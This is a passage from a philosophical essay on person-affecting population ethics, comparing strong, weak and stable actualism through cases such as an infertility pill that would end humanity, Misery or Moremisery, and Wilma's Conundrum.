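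Cohen extends the view to ordinary risk in a footnote. On this extension, an option is subjectively permissible if its expected permissibility is at least as great as that of every alternative. An option's expected permissibility is the probability-weighted average of how permissible it is relative to each world it might lead to. Cohen notes that his basic rule gives the same verdicts as Michael McDermott's harm minimization, on which we ought to choose the option that minimizes the total amount by which its people fall short of the best they could have had.

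Suppose we measure permissibility by these shortfalls, and that even if nobody takes the gamble, there is a fact about whether it would have succeeded. If people take the gamble, existing people fall short by 40 if it fails, for an expected shortfall of 8. If people choose the safe option, existing people fall short by 60 if the gamble would have succeeded, for an expected shortfall of 48. Successors never fall short, whether or not they are the same people. The gamble is then subjectively obligatory even for people who in fact choose the safe option, although strong actualism makes the safe option objectively obligatory for them.

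Thomas uses another coin case to object to minimizing expected harm. We can create Eve, who will have 100 if the coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. Creating her carries a tiny expected harm and not creating her carries none, so if we ought to minimize expected harm, we ought not to create her. Since anyone might have a bad life, the same reasoning would rule out having children quite generally. Thomas doesn't think Cohen intends exactly this calculation, but believes the case counts against Cohen's view either way. Rule A avoids the objection, because Eve's large gain in the likely outcomes outweighs her small loss in the unlikely one.

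### Thomas on the asymmetry under uncertainty

Thomas's own theory keeps the asymmetry but isn't actualist, since its verdicts don't depend on what people choose. He begins with three principles about when two choices call for the same treatment. They do if each person faces the same combinations of well-being with the same probabilities in both, if in every state of the world the same numbers of people face the same combinations, or if one choice is a scaled-up copy of the other. He proves that anyone who accepts all three principles and has a view about choices without risk is committed to a view about choices with risk.

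Suppose there is no risk, and Adam can either live alone with a welfare of 10 or have 9 while Eve and Cain also exist with 9 each. On what Thomas calls hard views, we ought to choose the first outcome, because creating happy people can't justify any loss to those who exist anyway. On soft views, either option is permissible, because the extra people's happiness can cancel our reason to spare Adam the loss but can't give us a duty to create them.

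To apply these views to the gamble, we separate the people who would exist under both options from those who would exist under only one, first for success and then for catastrophe. With the same successors, the first group's expected total is 880 under the gamble and 840 under the safe option, which favours the gamble by 40. The safe option also has a 20% chance of creating successors whom the gamble would not have created, worth 200 in expectation. On a hard view, the 200 can't count against the 40, so the gamble is required. On a soft view, the 200 cancels the 40 but can't make the safe option required, so people may choose either. With different successors the verdicts are the same, because the gamble still favours existing people by 40 and the safe option still offers 200 more in additional happy lives. None of Thomas's four theories, two hard and two soft, forbids the gamble.

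Thomas tests these theories on his own example. The status quo will probably lead to a great future, but it carries small, equal risks of extinction and of a drab future, in which lives are on average barely worth living and some are bad. Present people can either remove the extinction risk or replace the drab future with a great one, and each option requires the same sacrifice from them. All four theories rule out the status quo and permit preventing the drab future. Two rule out the status quo because of the bad lives that the drab future would contain. The other two do so because they require choosing the option with more expected well-being when two options have the same expected number of people. The soft theories also permit removing the extinction risk instead. Thomas thinks it would be difficult to alter the example so that any of the four theories required removing the extinction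 risk.

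## The objection that what is right cannot depend on what one does

Thomas's theories give the same verdict on the gamble whatever people choose. Strong actualism doesn't, and some philosophers think that is reason enough to reject it. They object to normative variance, which occurs when which options are permissible depends on which one people choose. In Spencer's notation, C(a) and C(b) differ for some options a and b. The infertility pill is an extreme example, because whether people take it or refuse it, what they do is the only permissible option. Campbell and Kaczmarek call a theory choice-dependent if an act's moral status depends in some way on whether the agent performs it.

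Normative variance requires that an option's status depend on which option people take in that very choice. Plenty of duties depend on what people do without meeting this condition. Someone who promises on Monday to help a friend move house on Tuesday acquires a duty by promising, but by Tuesday she has already made the promise, so she has the duty whether or not she turns up. An act's consequences can also matter without creating variance. A total utilitarian judges the pill by what would happen if people took it, and that is the same whether or not they do.

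### Prichard, Broome and the defenders of variance

H. A. Prichard gave an early statement of the objection in his lecture *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*. W. D. Ross reproduces much of it in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, one of his Gifford lectures. Prichard wrote that an obligation to do something "cannot possibly depend on actual performance of the action". He was arguing against the idea that being obligatory is a property of an act. If it were, an act would have that property only if somebody performed it, and a duty that nobody carried out would not exist. He concluded that an obligation is a fact about the person who has it. Gustafsson notes in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* that this was Prichard's main concern.

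Strong actualism implies that some duties exist only if people carry them out, such as the duty to refuse the pill. Prichard's remark therefore counts against it, but in the passage Ross quotes, Prichard treats the point as evident and doesn't argue for it. John Broome was similarly brief in 2004, when he called it "quite implausible" that a person's duty should vary with her own conduct and thought this cast severe doubt on actualism. Spencer also lists Narveson among the opponents of normative variance, so Narveson would not have welcomed strong actualism, even though his slogan did much to motivate person-affecting views.

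Howard-Snyder (2008), in *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!*, calls this principle the Principle of Normative Invariance and shows that arguments about actualism and other person-affecting views rely on it. She rebuts the arguments for the principle and offers five counterexamples. She concludes that it is false and that a version that avoided the counterexamples would no longer be interesting. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, grants that it seems paradoxical for what is right to depend on what one does, but argues that this dependence is not paradoxical in itself. He also points out that many normative theories besides actualism involve it. He does object to theories on which a person would do wrong whichever option she chose. Strong actualism has that result in some cases, but not in the case of the pill, because each option is permissible for the people who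 choose it.

### An answer that comes too late

A better argument for invariance concerns deliberation. Erik Carlson made it in *Consequentialism Reconsidered* (1995), and Bykvist sets it out in more detail. People who use a moral theory as a guide try to work out which of their options are permissible and then decide. If there is normative variance, they can't work this out without knowing which option they will choose. But someone who believes she will take an option has already settled the matter, so she has no reason to keep deliberating. If she believes she won't take it, it is no longer a serious possibility for her, and deliberating about it is just as pointless. So she can use the theory to find out what is permissible only once she no longer needs its guidance.

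An actualist might reply that a theory can be true even if people can't apply it in advance. An example from Prichard's lecture helps to test this. A driver is about to turn from a side road into a main road. If her duty depends on the facts, she ought to slow down only if there is traffic, so if the road turns out to be empty, she had no such duty. Prichard and Ross found this unacceptable and held that duty depends on what the driver thinks likely. Many consequentialists would accept the conclusion and say that she should still slow down as a precaution, because she can't see the road.

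The reply works less well for the pill. The driver doesn't know a fact that is independent of her decision, and she can find it out by looking. The only thing a generation considering the pill doesn't know is what it will decide. It can't take a precaution either, because if people don't know which option will turn out to be obligatory, refusing the pill is morally no safer than taking it.

Cohen's rule for undecided people avoids this problem, because they can apply it before they know what they will choose. In the pill case, the rule favours extinction. If people take the pill, everyone who ever exists has the best life they could have had. If they refuse it, each existing person falls short of that by 2, and the good lives of later generations can't make up for this, because the rule counts only shortfalls.

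### Spencer's narrowing reply

Spencer agrees that normative variance gets in the way of deliberation but doesn't think this matters much. On his account, the point of deliberating is to avoid impermissible options. People can't always narrow their options to those that are in fact permissible, but they can tell, without predicting anything, whether each one would be permissible if they chose it. They can then discard those that wouldn't be and choose among the rest, knowing their choice will be permissible.

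This method would go wrong if an option could be permissible only when people don't choose it, because they would then discard a permissible option. Spencer denies that this can happen, because he holds that whatever makes an option permissible must still be true if people choose it. He calls this principle Stability. Strong actualism allows options that are permissible only when not chosen, so strictly speaking the reply relies on his revised theory, stable actualism. But the two theories agree about the pill.

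In Joy or Nothing, both options remain after the narrowing, and Spencer thinks this is exactly right. He compares the choice to that of Buridan's ass, which stands between two bales of hay and has no reason to prefer either. To reach a bale, the ass needs an act of will as well as sound deliberation, and Spencer thinks the same is true of people who haven't decided whether to create Joy.

Spencer also considers whether normative variance is compatible with a link between permission and reasoning. Perhaps a fact can make an option permissible only if someone could reason soundly from that fact to choosing the option. He sees no conflict, because people who don't create Joy could act on the true reason that not creating her maximizes value. The corresponding reason for taking the pill is that it is best for actual people. That is true if they take it, but an undecided generation has no grounds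 for believing it unless they already expect to take the pill. Their reasoning would have no false premises, but they could use it only after they had more or less made up their minds, which was Bykvist's original worry.

They could instead reason that if they take the pill, taking it will have been best for everyone who ever exists, which they can know beforehand. But they can also know that if they refuse it, refusing will have been best overall for everyone who ever exists. Neither conditional gives them a reason to choose one option over the other.

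### Narrowing the options in the pill case

Spencer doesn't discuss extinction, but his method applies to it easily. It rules out some ways of ending humanity, such as a war or a version of the pill that leaves existing people worse off. It can also rule out survival, leaving the pill as the only permissible option, if refusing it would lead to only a few more people or if the actualist ranks outcomes by average well-being.

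With the original pill and enough future people, both options survive, and the generation has to choose between them by an act of will. The comparison with Buridan's ass is weaker here. The bales are equally good whichever the ass chooses, and Joy's absence is no better or worse than her existence for anyone who is actual if she is never created. The pill involves no such tie, because each option is clearly better than the other if people choose it. A generation that decided by tossing a coin would have done the only permissible thing, whichever way the coin landed.

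Both options remain permissible however many later lives the pill would prevent and however little existing people would gain from it. People trying to decide might well expect a moral theory to be sensitive to such differences.

Even theories without normative variance can leave open the most important choice humanity could face, so actualism's variance is not the only feature that can make a theory useless for that choice. Weak actualism judges each option by the interests of those who would exist if people chose it, so it permits both taking and refusing the pill, whatever they do. Bennett's rule also permits both. Necessitarianism, which has no variance in this case, requires people to take it. None of these views counts the happiness of people who never exist as a reason to refuse, so someone who thinks the choice should depend on the stakes can object to all of them.

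The options that survive Spencer's narrowing are exactly the ones that weak actualism permits. While people are undecided, strong actualism gives them the same guidance as weak actualism. It adds only a verdict on the option they reject, which comes too late to influence their choice. In the pill case, it also implies two obligations that nobody can violate, because people are obligated to take the pill only if they take it and to refuse it only if they refuse it. It is hard to see what purpose such obligations serve, since they can't guide people beforehand and nobody can be at fault for ignoring them.

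So Spencer seems right that an open choice is harmless in Joy or Nothing, at least for anyone who accepts that we may decline to create happy people. Someone who accepts this for one person but not for all later generations has to explain why the number matters. Neither Bykvist's argument nor Spencer's reply addresses that question.

Normative variance does create a separate problem when the person applying the theory isn't the one deciding. Suppose a scientist has no say in whether people take the pill, but opinion polls convince her that nearly everyone will. Bykvist's argument doesn't apply to her, because she can predict the choice without having made it. If she is a strong actualist, she should conclude that taking the pill is probably obligatory and that campaigning against it would mean campaigning for something wrong. If the polls pointed the other way, she should conclude the opposite.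 Yet if she campaigned against the pill and won, refusing would have been obligatory all along. A prediction about what people will do seems a poor reason for thinking they ought to do it. Weak actualism doesn't have this problem, because her forecast doesn't affect what it permits.

### How close Spencer's parallels come to extinction

Spencer offers several cases outside population ethics, or on its edge, in which an option seems permissible only if people choose it. He admits that each can be resisted, but argues that because the cases are many and varied, anyone who denies that self-justifying permission is possible has a lot to explain away.

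Abortion is the closest analogue to extinction, because that choice may also settle whether there is anyone whose interests count. Spencer takes Harman's Actual Future Principle to imply that abortion is permissible only if it takes place, but Harman holds that early abortion is acceptable whether or not it takes place. Spencer's result follows only if one also judges unchosen options as the strong actualist does, and whether to judge them that way is what is in dispute.

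The adoption case is more persuasive. An agent can adopt A, whose life would improve considerably, or B, whose life would improve slightly more. Parents are allowed to give their own child a smaller benefit rather than give a stranger's child a larger one. If the agent adopts A, A is her own child, so favouring A seems permissible. If she adopts B, choosing A would have been wrong, because it would have meant giving a smaller benefit to somebody else's child.

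But A and B both exist whatever the agent does, and both count. Her choice affects only how much weight she may give to each. The adoption case also depends on the benefits being nearly equal. If B would die without her help and A would only get a nicer bedroom, few people would think adopting A became right because A was then her child. Parental partiality has limits, while an actualist gives merely possible people no weight at all, so no number of them can make the pill wrong for a generation that takes it. The adoption case supports, at most, a milder view on which existing people's interests count for more.

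In Spencer's third case, which concerns prudence, an agent can move to Town or to Glad City. If she moves to Glad City, she will come to prefer it to Town, but if she moves to Town, she will become indifferent between them. Spencer suggests that moving to Town is prudent only if she does it, while moving to Glad City is prudent either way. The case has the same structure as Joy or Nothing. It would resemble the pill case only if each place made her prefer it to the other.

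Here the agent's preferences depend on what she chooses, but she exists either way. Even so, it isn't clear that her later preferences determine what was prudent. Suppose that life in Town would ruin her health but also make her stop minding that it had. Her later indifference would be poor evidence that the move had been sensible, and most people would want to know what she lost by moving.

The last parallel is about belief. Someone believes a proposition that is unlikely on her evidence, and knows she believes it. She then learns something that makes the proposition very likely if and only if she believes it. For example, a patient who is convinced against the odds that she will recover might learn that patients with her illness nearly always recover if they expect to and hardly ever recover if they don't. It is now reasonable for her to believe that she will recover, though it would not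 be if she didn't believe it.

This is a convincing case of self-justifying permission, and it seems to refute the idea that such permissions are incoherent. But we can learn less from it about extinction. The patient's belief is reasonable because it is probably true, and any other belief she held would have to meet the same standard. When people take the pill, their choice changes the standard, because it determines whose well-being counts toward the total.

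### Making an act right by doing it

Some people will feel that all this misses what is wrong with the actualist permission. It seems too convenient that a generation could make extinction permissible by bringing it about. This objection differs from the worry about deliberation because it applies even if the generation found it easy to decide.

The objection is too strong if it means that choosing an option is always enough to justify it, since existing people count whichever option is chosen. Nor can a generation escape blame by killing the people who would have objected, because those people existed and an actualist counts their loss in full. The pill removes objections only by preventing people from existing, and actualists and their critics disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

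Strong actualism still has an odd consequence for warnings. A warning that drunk driving is wrong is true whether or not anybody listens, but if a strong actualist warns a generation that taking the pill would be wrong, her warning is true only if they refuse the pill. If they take it, they have done nothing wrong, and she was mistaken. Spencer's Stability principle doesn't help, because it requires only that a justification survive when people act on it, not that it would also have been available if they had held back.

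A critic could propose that second requirement, but the case of Spencer's patient is a reason not to impose it on every kind of permission. It would be more plausible as a rule about what people owe to others. People who want to justify a choice to those it affects shouldn't be able to rely on a fact that their choice alone creates. A strong actualist can answer that if people take the pill, they can address their justification to everyone who ever exists, so nobody is left out. The critic will want to include the people who would have existed otherwise, but then the argument is no longer about normative variance.

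### Approval from the people who remain

Spencer's remaining argument appeals to how people should feel about a choice afterwards. He thinks an option is permissible exactly when it looks worth choosing in retrospect. His main example is the choice between creating Joy, who would be happy, and creating Lesserjoy, who would be less happy. If people create Lesserjoy, he thinks they should be glad and shouldn't wish they had created Joy instead. He takes this as evidence that creating Lesserjoy was permissible, because it would be odd if people should be glad to have done something they knew beforehand was wrong.

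In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, Chappell agrees that the gladness can be fitting, because people become attached to whoever they create, but he argues that this attachment doesn't justify the original choice. He thinks that people should treat who will exist as an open question before they choose, and he finds it perverse to prefer the less happy life at that stage. Spencer himself cites Harman and Kieran Setiya as rejecting the link between gladness and permissibility, although Setiya shares Spencer's intuition about Lesserjoy.

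In the comments below Chappell's post, Spencer distinguishes two kinds of gladness. Someone who picks $5 when she could have had $10 may be weakly glad to be $5 richer, but she can't be strongly glad, since she would prefer to have picked the $10. Spencer thinks that people who create Lesserjoy should be strongly glad. If their choice was still wrong, he argues, the right order of preference between the two options must have changed after they chose, and he can't see why a mere difference in time should matter morally. Chappell replies that what matters is whether it is settled that Lesserjoy will exist, not the time itself. People's partiality should begin once this is settled, which it isn't while they are still deliberating. He suspects that Spencer judges permissibility by all the facts, including facts about the future, while he himself judges it from the agent's point of view.

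Chappell has the stronger position on Lesserjoy, because his account explains both the gladness and why it would be strange to aim at the worse life. But his account doesn't apply straightforwardly to the pill, because a generation that takes the pill has created nobody to become attached to. If its members are glad, it is because each of them has a well-being of 10 instead of 8. Their gladness is fitting only if they are entitled to ignore the lives they prevented, so it can't be used to show that they are entitled to ignore them.

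Everyone's approval adds little. Suppose an airline cancelled a route and surveyed only passengers who flew on its other routes and had benefited from the change. A high approval rating would be unsurprising, and it wouldn't measure how the cancellation affected those who had used the cancelled route. The last generation's approval is unanimous for a similar reason, except that the airline's former passengers exist and could be asked. The absence of regret, which von Wright thought made extinction a trifle, is also to be expected whether or not extinction was a great loss.

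The same caution applies if people refuse the pill. Billions of later people might then be glad that their ancestors refused, but they would exist only because of the refusal, and their gladness would be as predictable as that of the last generation. Each choice produces a population that mostly approves of it, so a generation that is still undecided can't use expected approval to choose between taking the pill and refusing it.

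## Choices that are wrong whichever way one chooses, and the proposed repairs

On strong actualism, a generation deciding about the infertility pill acts rightly whichever option it chooses, but if the people it might create would be miserable, it can act wrongly whichever it chooses. Spencer, who is sympathetic to actualism, considers the second result a fatal defect, and he and others have revised the theory to remove it.

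The trouble begins with a choice he calls Misery or Nothing. We can create Misery, who would certainly have a miserable life, or create nobody, and no one else is affected. If we give her life an invented value of −10, the matrix is:

| | Create Misery | Don't create Misery |
|---|---|---|
| If people create Misery | −10 | 0 |
| If people don't create Misery | 0 | 0 |

If people create Misery, she counts, and creating her was wrong. If they don't, she is a merely possible person, so her suffering doesn't count and the options tie. Creating her is therefore permissible, but only if nobody does it. This permission is self-defeating, or "elusive" in Spencer's terms. An option a has an elusive permission when a is not in C(a) but is in C(b) for some other option b.

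Strong actualism therefore fails to explain half of the procreation asymmetry. People who decide not to create Misery seem to have done what they were obligated to do, but strong actualism implies that they merely picked one of two permissible options. Spencer adds that creating Misery looks like a bad choice in retrospect whether or not people made it.

### Harman's objection

Harman (2004) makes the objection in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, using the example of a policy on radioactive waste. A permissive policy would save present people some inconvenience, but it would cause pain, early death and deformity among later people who would not have existed under the safe policy. Harman holds that adopting the permissive policy is wrong whether or not anyone adopts it. What she calls the Bad Method begins by listing everyone who actually exists, so people who use it will miss this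 wrong if they keep the safe policy.

Harman's example fits strong actualism less neatly than Misery or Nothing does. She assumes that most of the victims would still have lives worth living, so an actualist who adds up well-being could find that the permissive policy was right if people adopted it. Harman avoids this result because she thinks an act can harm someone without leaving her worse off. Actualists who reject that account of harm still have to deal with miserable lives, and Campbell and Kaczmarek restate the objection using such lives. In their version, the wrongness of creating a miserable person is "modally robust", meaning that it doesn't depend on which world people bring about.

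A strong actualist can agree with part of this. Even if nobody creates Misery, strong actualism implies that people would have acted wrongly if they had created her, because she would then have been actual. This assumes that "actual" refers to whichever world the people making the choice live in. Cohen defends that reading by pointing out that if "actual" always referred to our world, Sherlock Holmes would have to ignore Watson's interests and do what he could for Tom Cruise.

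The permission to create Misery never excuses anyone, because creating her would remove the permission. This makes it less alarming than it first sounds. But the strong actualist still has to say that creating her is permissible in the world where nobody does, and has no explanation of why people in that world were required not to create her.

### When every choice is wrong

In Misery or Nothing, people can at least avoid acting wrongly by creating nobody. Spencer's Misery or Moremisery takes that option away. We must create either Misery or a different person, Moremisery, whose life would be even worse. With invented values of −5 and −10, the matrix is:

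| | Create Misery | Create Moremisery |
|---|---|---|
| If people create Misery | −5 | 0 |
| If people create Moremisery | 0 | −10 |

On strong actualism, if people create Misery, her welfare counts and Moremisery's doesn't. Misery's welfare is −5. If they had created Moremisery instead, the total would have been 0, because Misery would not have existed, so they ought to have created Moremisery. By the same reasoning, if they create Moremisery, they ought to have created Misery. People are therefore obligated to create whichever of the two they don't create.

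Spencer is open to the view that people must create Misery, and to the view that both options are wrong. But he thinks it is clearly false that people who create Misery ought to have created someone who would suffer more.

Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, and Bykvist both treat cases like this as a reason to reject strong actualism. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Hare describes a person who knows, before making up her mind, that whatever she does will be wrong and that something else she could have done will be right. He calls her "weakly fated" to do what she ought not to do. Bykvist grants that one available act is always right, but finds this "cold comfort" because the agent has no way to comply with the theory.

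In Misery or Moremisery, exactly one option is obligatory and the other is wrong, but which is which depends on what people do. Gustafsson calls this a variance dilemma, in which at least one option isn't wrong, no two options are both obligatory, and each option would be wrong if people chose it. This differs, Gustafsson points out, from the two usual kinds of moral dilemma: obligation dilemmas, in which more than one option is obligatory, and prohibition dilemmas, in which every option is wrong.

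The distinction matters because many philosophers believe in ordinary dilemmas, and a strong actualist might hope to borrow their arguments. These philosophers often cite cases like Sophie's choice, in which someone must decide which of two innocent people will suffer a horrible fate. The claim that Sophie does wrong either way is at least intelligible, since she fails one person whatever she does. Spencer thinks the case for a dilemma is even stronger when people must create one of two equally miserable people, because either choice is better for nobody and much worse for the only person it affects. But an argument that both options are wrong doesn't help the strong actualist, who has to say that the rejected option was right.

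People who follow Cohen's rule of subjective permissibility would at least choose Misery. Campbell and Kaczmarek are still troubled, because these people would know that their choice is objectively wrong and that the alternative is right.

### A variance dilemma about extinction

The same structure can arise in a choice about whether humanity continues. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planet is becoming uninhabitable. Each existing person will have a well-being of 10 if people go on having children, who will support them in old age, but 8 if they have none and humanity dies out. The descendants would have −10 each. If the two groups are the same size, one person from each can stand for everybody, and the strong actualist's matrix is:

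| | Total for dying out | Total for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| If people let humanity die out | 8 | 10 |
| If people continue | 8 | 0 |

Under actualism, if people let humanity die out, only existing people count, and they would have been better off with children, so letting humanity die out is wrong. If people continue the species, their descendants' misery counts as well, so continuing is also wrong.

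Harman discusses a milder choice, in which radioactive waste will harm people several generations from now unless humanity stops having children. She thinks it is permissible to keep having children, because dying out would be a serious enough loss to those alive now and to the last generation. Her conclusion is harder to apply to the uninhabitable planet, where the descendants would have lives worse than nothing.

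### Weak actualism

One possible repair is to count the suffering of merely possible people but not their happiness. Spencer mentions this idea, citing Parfit, and objects that it is mysterious why a restriction to actual people should apply to happiness but not to suffering. The repair would remove the permission to create Misery, but it would not change the verdict on the infertility pill, because the pill prevents only happy lives.

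Another repair, which Hare called weak actualism, judges each option by the interests of the people who would exist if it were chosen. Each option has its own row in the matrix, and it is permissible if and only if no other option has a higher value in that row.

In its own row, creating Misery has a value of −10 and creating nobody has a value of 0, so creating Misery is wrong. Creating nobody ties for the highest value in its own row, so it is permissible. The weak actualist consults both rows whatever people do, so neither verdict depends on what they choose, and this removes the self-defeating permission.

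Campbell and Kaczmarek think the name is misleading, because the theory doesn't assess options relative to the actual world, and they call it conditional maximization instead. The people who would exist if an option were chosen are the actual people if that option is in fact chosen, so the theory always agrees with strong actualism about the option people take. The two can disagree only about the options people reject. Cohen notes that Hare reserved the term "moral actualism" for what the two theories share.

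Weak actualism therefore still permits people to take the infertility pill. With Roberts's figures and groups of equal size, taking the pill leads by 10 to 8 among the people who would exist if it were taken, and refusing it leads by 18 to 10 among those who would exist if it were refused. Weak actualism differs from strong actualism only in also permitting the option people don't choose.

Weak actualism does less well with Misery or Moremisery. Creating Misery has −5 in its own row against 0 for the alternative, and creating Moremisery has −10 against 0, so both are wrong whatever people do, which turns the variance dilemma into a prohibition dilemma. The verdict would be the same if Moremisery's life were a thousand times worse than Misery's, because an option's permissibility depends only on whether it is the best in its own row, not on how far it falls short.

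Gustafsson adds that weak actualism violates some compelling principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Normally, if one of two options is wrong, the other is obligatory. But in Misery or Moremisery, weak actualism implies that both options are wrong, so each would also have to be obligatory.

Campbell and Kaczmarek regard the dilemma as a serious problem. Spencer isn't sure that dilemmas are impossible, and he rejects weak actualism for a different reason. He thinks that once people have created Joy, who is happy, not creating her would have been wrong, but weak actualism implies that it would have been permissible.

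### Stable actualism

Spencer proposes a theory that agrees with strong actualism about Joy and with weak actualism about Misery. He calls it stable actualism. It uses both of the rows that the other two theories use:

1. Look at the row for the option people in fact choose, and pick out whichever options have the highest value in it.
2. Look at each of those options in its own row, and keep it only if it has the highest value there too.
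3. If any options remain, permit those and forbid all the others.

An option stably maximizes value if it is best for the people who actually exist and would still be best for the people who would exist if it were chosen.

Suppose nobody creates Misery. Both options pass the first test, because they tie at 0. Creating her fails the second, because in its own row it scores −10 and creating nobody scores 0. That leaves only creating nobody. If people do create Misery, creating her fails the first test, which again leaves only creating nobody. So creating her is wrong whether or not people do it.

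With Joy, the verdicts are the same as on strong actualism, because every option that passes the first test also passes the second.

The second test does not change the verdict on the infertility pill. If people take the pill, taking it is the only option that passes the first test, and it also passes the second because that test uses the same row. If people refuse the pill, refusing passes both tests in the same way. Whichever option people choose is therefore obligatory, as on strong actualism.

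This holds for any option. Applying the second test to the option people have chosen means checking the same row again. The test can therefore rule out options that people rejected, but it can never rule out a chosen option that strong actualism permits.

### Regret, and the two completions

In Misery or Moremisery, no option passes both tests, and stable actualism gives no verdict. Spencer offers two ways to complete it. On hardline actualism, only options that stably maximize value are permissible, so if no option does, every option is wrong. On hierarchical actualism, people who have no such option must choose the option with the least regret.

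Here, an option's regret is the highest value in its row minus its own value in that row. It measures how much better people could have done for everyone who would exist if they took that option. With the figures above, creating Misery has a regret of 0 − (−5) = 5, and creating Moremisery has a regret of 0 − (−10) = 10. Hierarchical actualism therefore requires people to create Misery, whatever they actually do. If the two lives would be equally miserable, the regrets are equal and people may create either.

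Spencer thinks that both completions are clearly better than strong actualism and that even the hardline version is defensible. Chappell, in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, prefers the hierarchical version. The table compares the verdicts of both completions with those of the earlier theories.

| View | Creating Misery instead of nobody | Misery or Moremisery | Pill, if people take it | Pill, if people refuse it |
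|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong actualism | Wrong only if people do it | Must create the one they don't create | Must take it | Must refuse it |
| Weak actualism | Always wrong | Both wrong | May do either | May do either |
| Hardline actualism | Always wrong | Both wrong | Must take it | Must refuse it |
| Hierarchical actualism | Always wrong | Must create Misery | Must take it | Must refuse it |

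The two completions agree about the pill because they differ only when no option stably maximizes value. Taking the pill has a regret of 10 − 10 = 0, however many happy lives it prevents, and refusing it has a regret of 18 − 18 = 0. Campbell and Kaczmarek use a case they call the Parent Trap to show that having three options can change what some of these theories permit.

On the uninhabitable planet, hardline actualism again makes both options wrong. Hierarchical actualism instead implies that people ought to let humanity die out, which seems right if the alternative is to create miserable people for a fairly small benefit. Dying out has a regret of 10 − 8 = 2, because existing people could have had the support of children, whereas continuing has a larger regret of 8 − 0 = 8.

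But that verdict depends on how miserable the descendants would be. Suppose they would have −3 each instead of −10. In its own row, continuing then has a total of 10 − 3 = 7 and dying out has 8, so continuing has a regret of 1. Dying out still has a regret of 2, because the descendants don't count in its row. Hierarchical actualism then requires people to continue, although this means creating miserable people whose suffering outweighs what existing people gain.

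The existing people's gain of 2 counts twice in the comparison. It offsets some of the descendants' misery in the row for continuing, and it is also the whole regret of dying out. Dying out is therefore permissible only if the descendants' misery is at least twice the gain. Someone drawn to actualism because they think creating miserable people is wrong would probably not accept this. Hardline actualism avoids the result, but only by implying that both options are wrong.

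### The argument from Stability

Stable actualism could look ad hoc, because Spencer keeps strong actualism's self-justifying permissions, which suit the procreation asymmetry, and discards its self-defeating ones. His independent reason for treating them differently is the Stability principle: if some fact makes it permissible to choose an option, that fact would still have held if people had chosen it.

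His argument against self-defeating permission adds two assumptions, which he calls Derivative Elusive Permissions and Necessitation. Suppose nobody creates Misery, and that creating her is nevertheless permissible. By Derivative Elusive Permissions, some fact must make it permissible. By Stability, that fact would still have held if people had created her. By Necessitation, a fact that makes an option permissible guarantees that it is permissible. So creating her would still have been permissible if people had done it, and the permission isn't self-defeating. The obvious candidate for such a fact is that creating her would be worse for no actual person, but it fails because creating her would have made it false.

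Self-justifying permission passes the same test. Taking the pill is permissible because it is best for all actual people, and that is true in the world where people take it.

Spencer supports the principle with cases about belief. Someone's record of honest dealing might make it likely that he would be a good politician, but believing this about himself would be strong evidence that he wouldn't be. It seems that he shouldn't believe it, however likely it is now, because if he did, his evidence would no longer support it.

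He also points to similar cases in decision theory, including Andy Egan's Psychopath Button. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he would like to live in a world without them. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it has the higher expected value only because he is confident he won't press it, and it doesn't seem rational to press it on that basis.

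These cases provide a good argument against self-defeating permission, whatever one's view about who counts morally. Chappell rejects actualism's restriction to actual people but still accepts Stability. He observes that if people create Misery because they gave her interests little weight, they make her actual and so remove their reason for giving her interests little weight. This doesn't happen if they give little weight to Joy's interest in existing and don't create her.

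The reasoning behind the condition on permissions seems to apply to prohibitions too. One could require that a fact makes an option wrong only if that fact would still have held had people chosen the option. This would rule out self-justifying permission. If people refuse the pill, stable actualism makes taking it wrong, because taking it would be worse overall for the people who actually exist. But many of those people exist only because of the refusal, so the fact that makes taking the pill wrong would not have held if people had taken it.

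Spencer could reply that people use a permission by taking an option but obey a prohibition by not taking it. Those who refuse the pill are therefore obeying a prohibition that applies to them, while nobody could ever use the permission to create Misery. That difference is real, but it doesn't seem to be enough. A parking permit that expired whenever somebody parked would be useless, and so would a parking ban that lapsed whenever somebody parked, because the ban would apply to every driver who obeyed it but never make it wrong for anyone to park.

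If Spencer is right about the patient who will probably recover only if she expects to, the matching condition can't hold for every kind of norm. While she doesn't expect to recover, her odds are poor, so it is unreasonable for her to believe she will. If she did believe it, her odds would improve and the belief would be reasonable. But the case shows only that some prohibitions lapse when someone violates them. It gives no reason to think that a prohibition on ending humanity is one of them.

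Stability therefore gives Spencer a good reason to reject self-defeating permission, but no reason to accept self-justifying permission. It doesn't favour stable actualism over weak actualism either. Whether an option is best in its own row never depends on what people choose, so a permission based on this can't disappear when people use it. The choice between the two theories depends on whether, once Joy exists, it would have been wrong not to create her. People who take the pill act permissibly on either theory.

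Stability is also compatible with forbidding the pill. In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, Chappell combines it with a modest partiality towards people who will exist anyway, while still giving some weight to the happiness of people who might never exist. Suppose, for illustration, that each existing person's well-being counts double. If the two groups are the same size, taking the pill scores 20. Refusing it scores 26, with 16 from existing people and 10 from future people. Refusing is obligatory whatever people choose, because the future people's 10 counts even if those people never exist.

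## How a third option can remove the permission

The infertility pill gives people two options, and every version of actualism discussed so far permits a generation to take it. Campbell and Kaczmarek found that adding a third option can remove this kind of permission, even if choosing the third option would be wrong. Their example concerns one woman and one possible child, but it extends to a generation that could end humanity.

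### Wilma's Conundrum

Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. Having a child would still meet her emotional needs, so she would be better off with a miserable child than with none. If she took a cure before conceiving, her child Pebbles would be happy. But the cure would be so expensive and so hard on her body that she would be far worse off than if she stayed childless.

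| | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | never exists |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

The actualist's matrix is:

| | Childless | No cure | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Wilma stays childless | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| If she has Pebbles without the cure | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| If she takes the cure | 10 | 11 | 12 |

If Wilma stays childless, only she counts, and she would have been better off, with a well-being of 12, if she had had a miserable child. Staying childless is therefore wrong. Having Pebbles without the cure is also wrong, because Pebbles then counts too, and the cure would have raised their total well-being from 11 to 12. Taking the cure is the only option that is best for the people who exist if Wilma chooses it.

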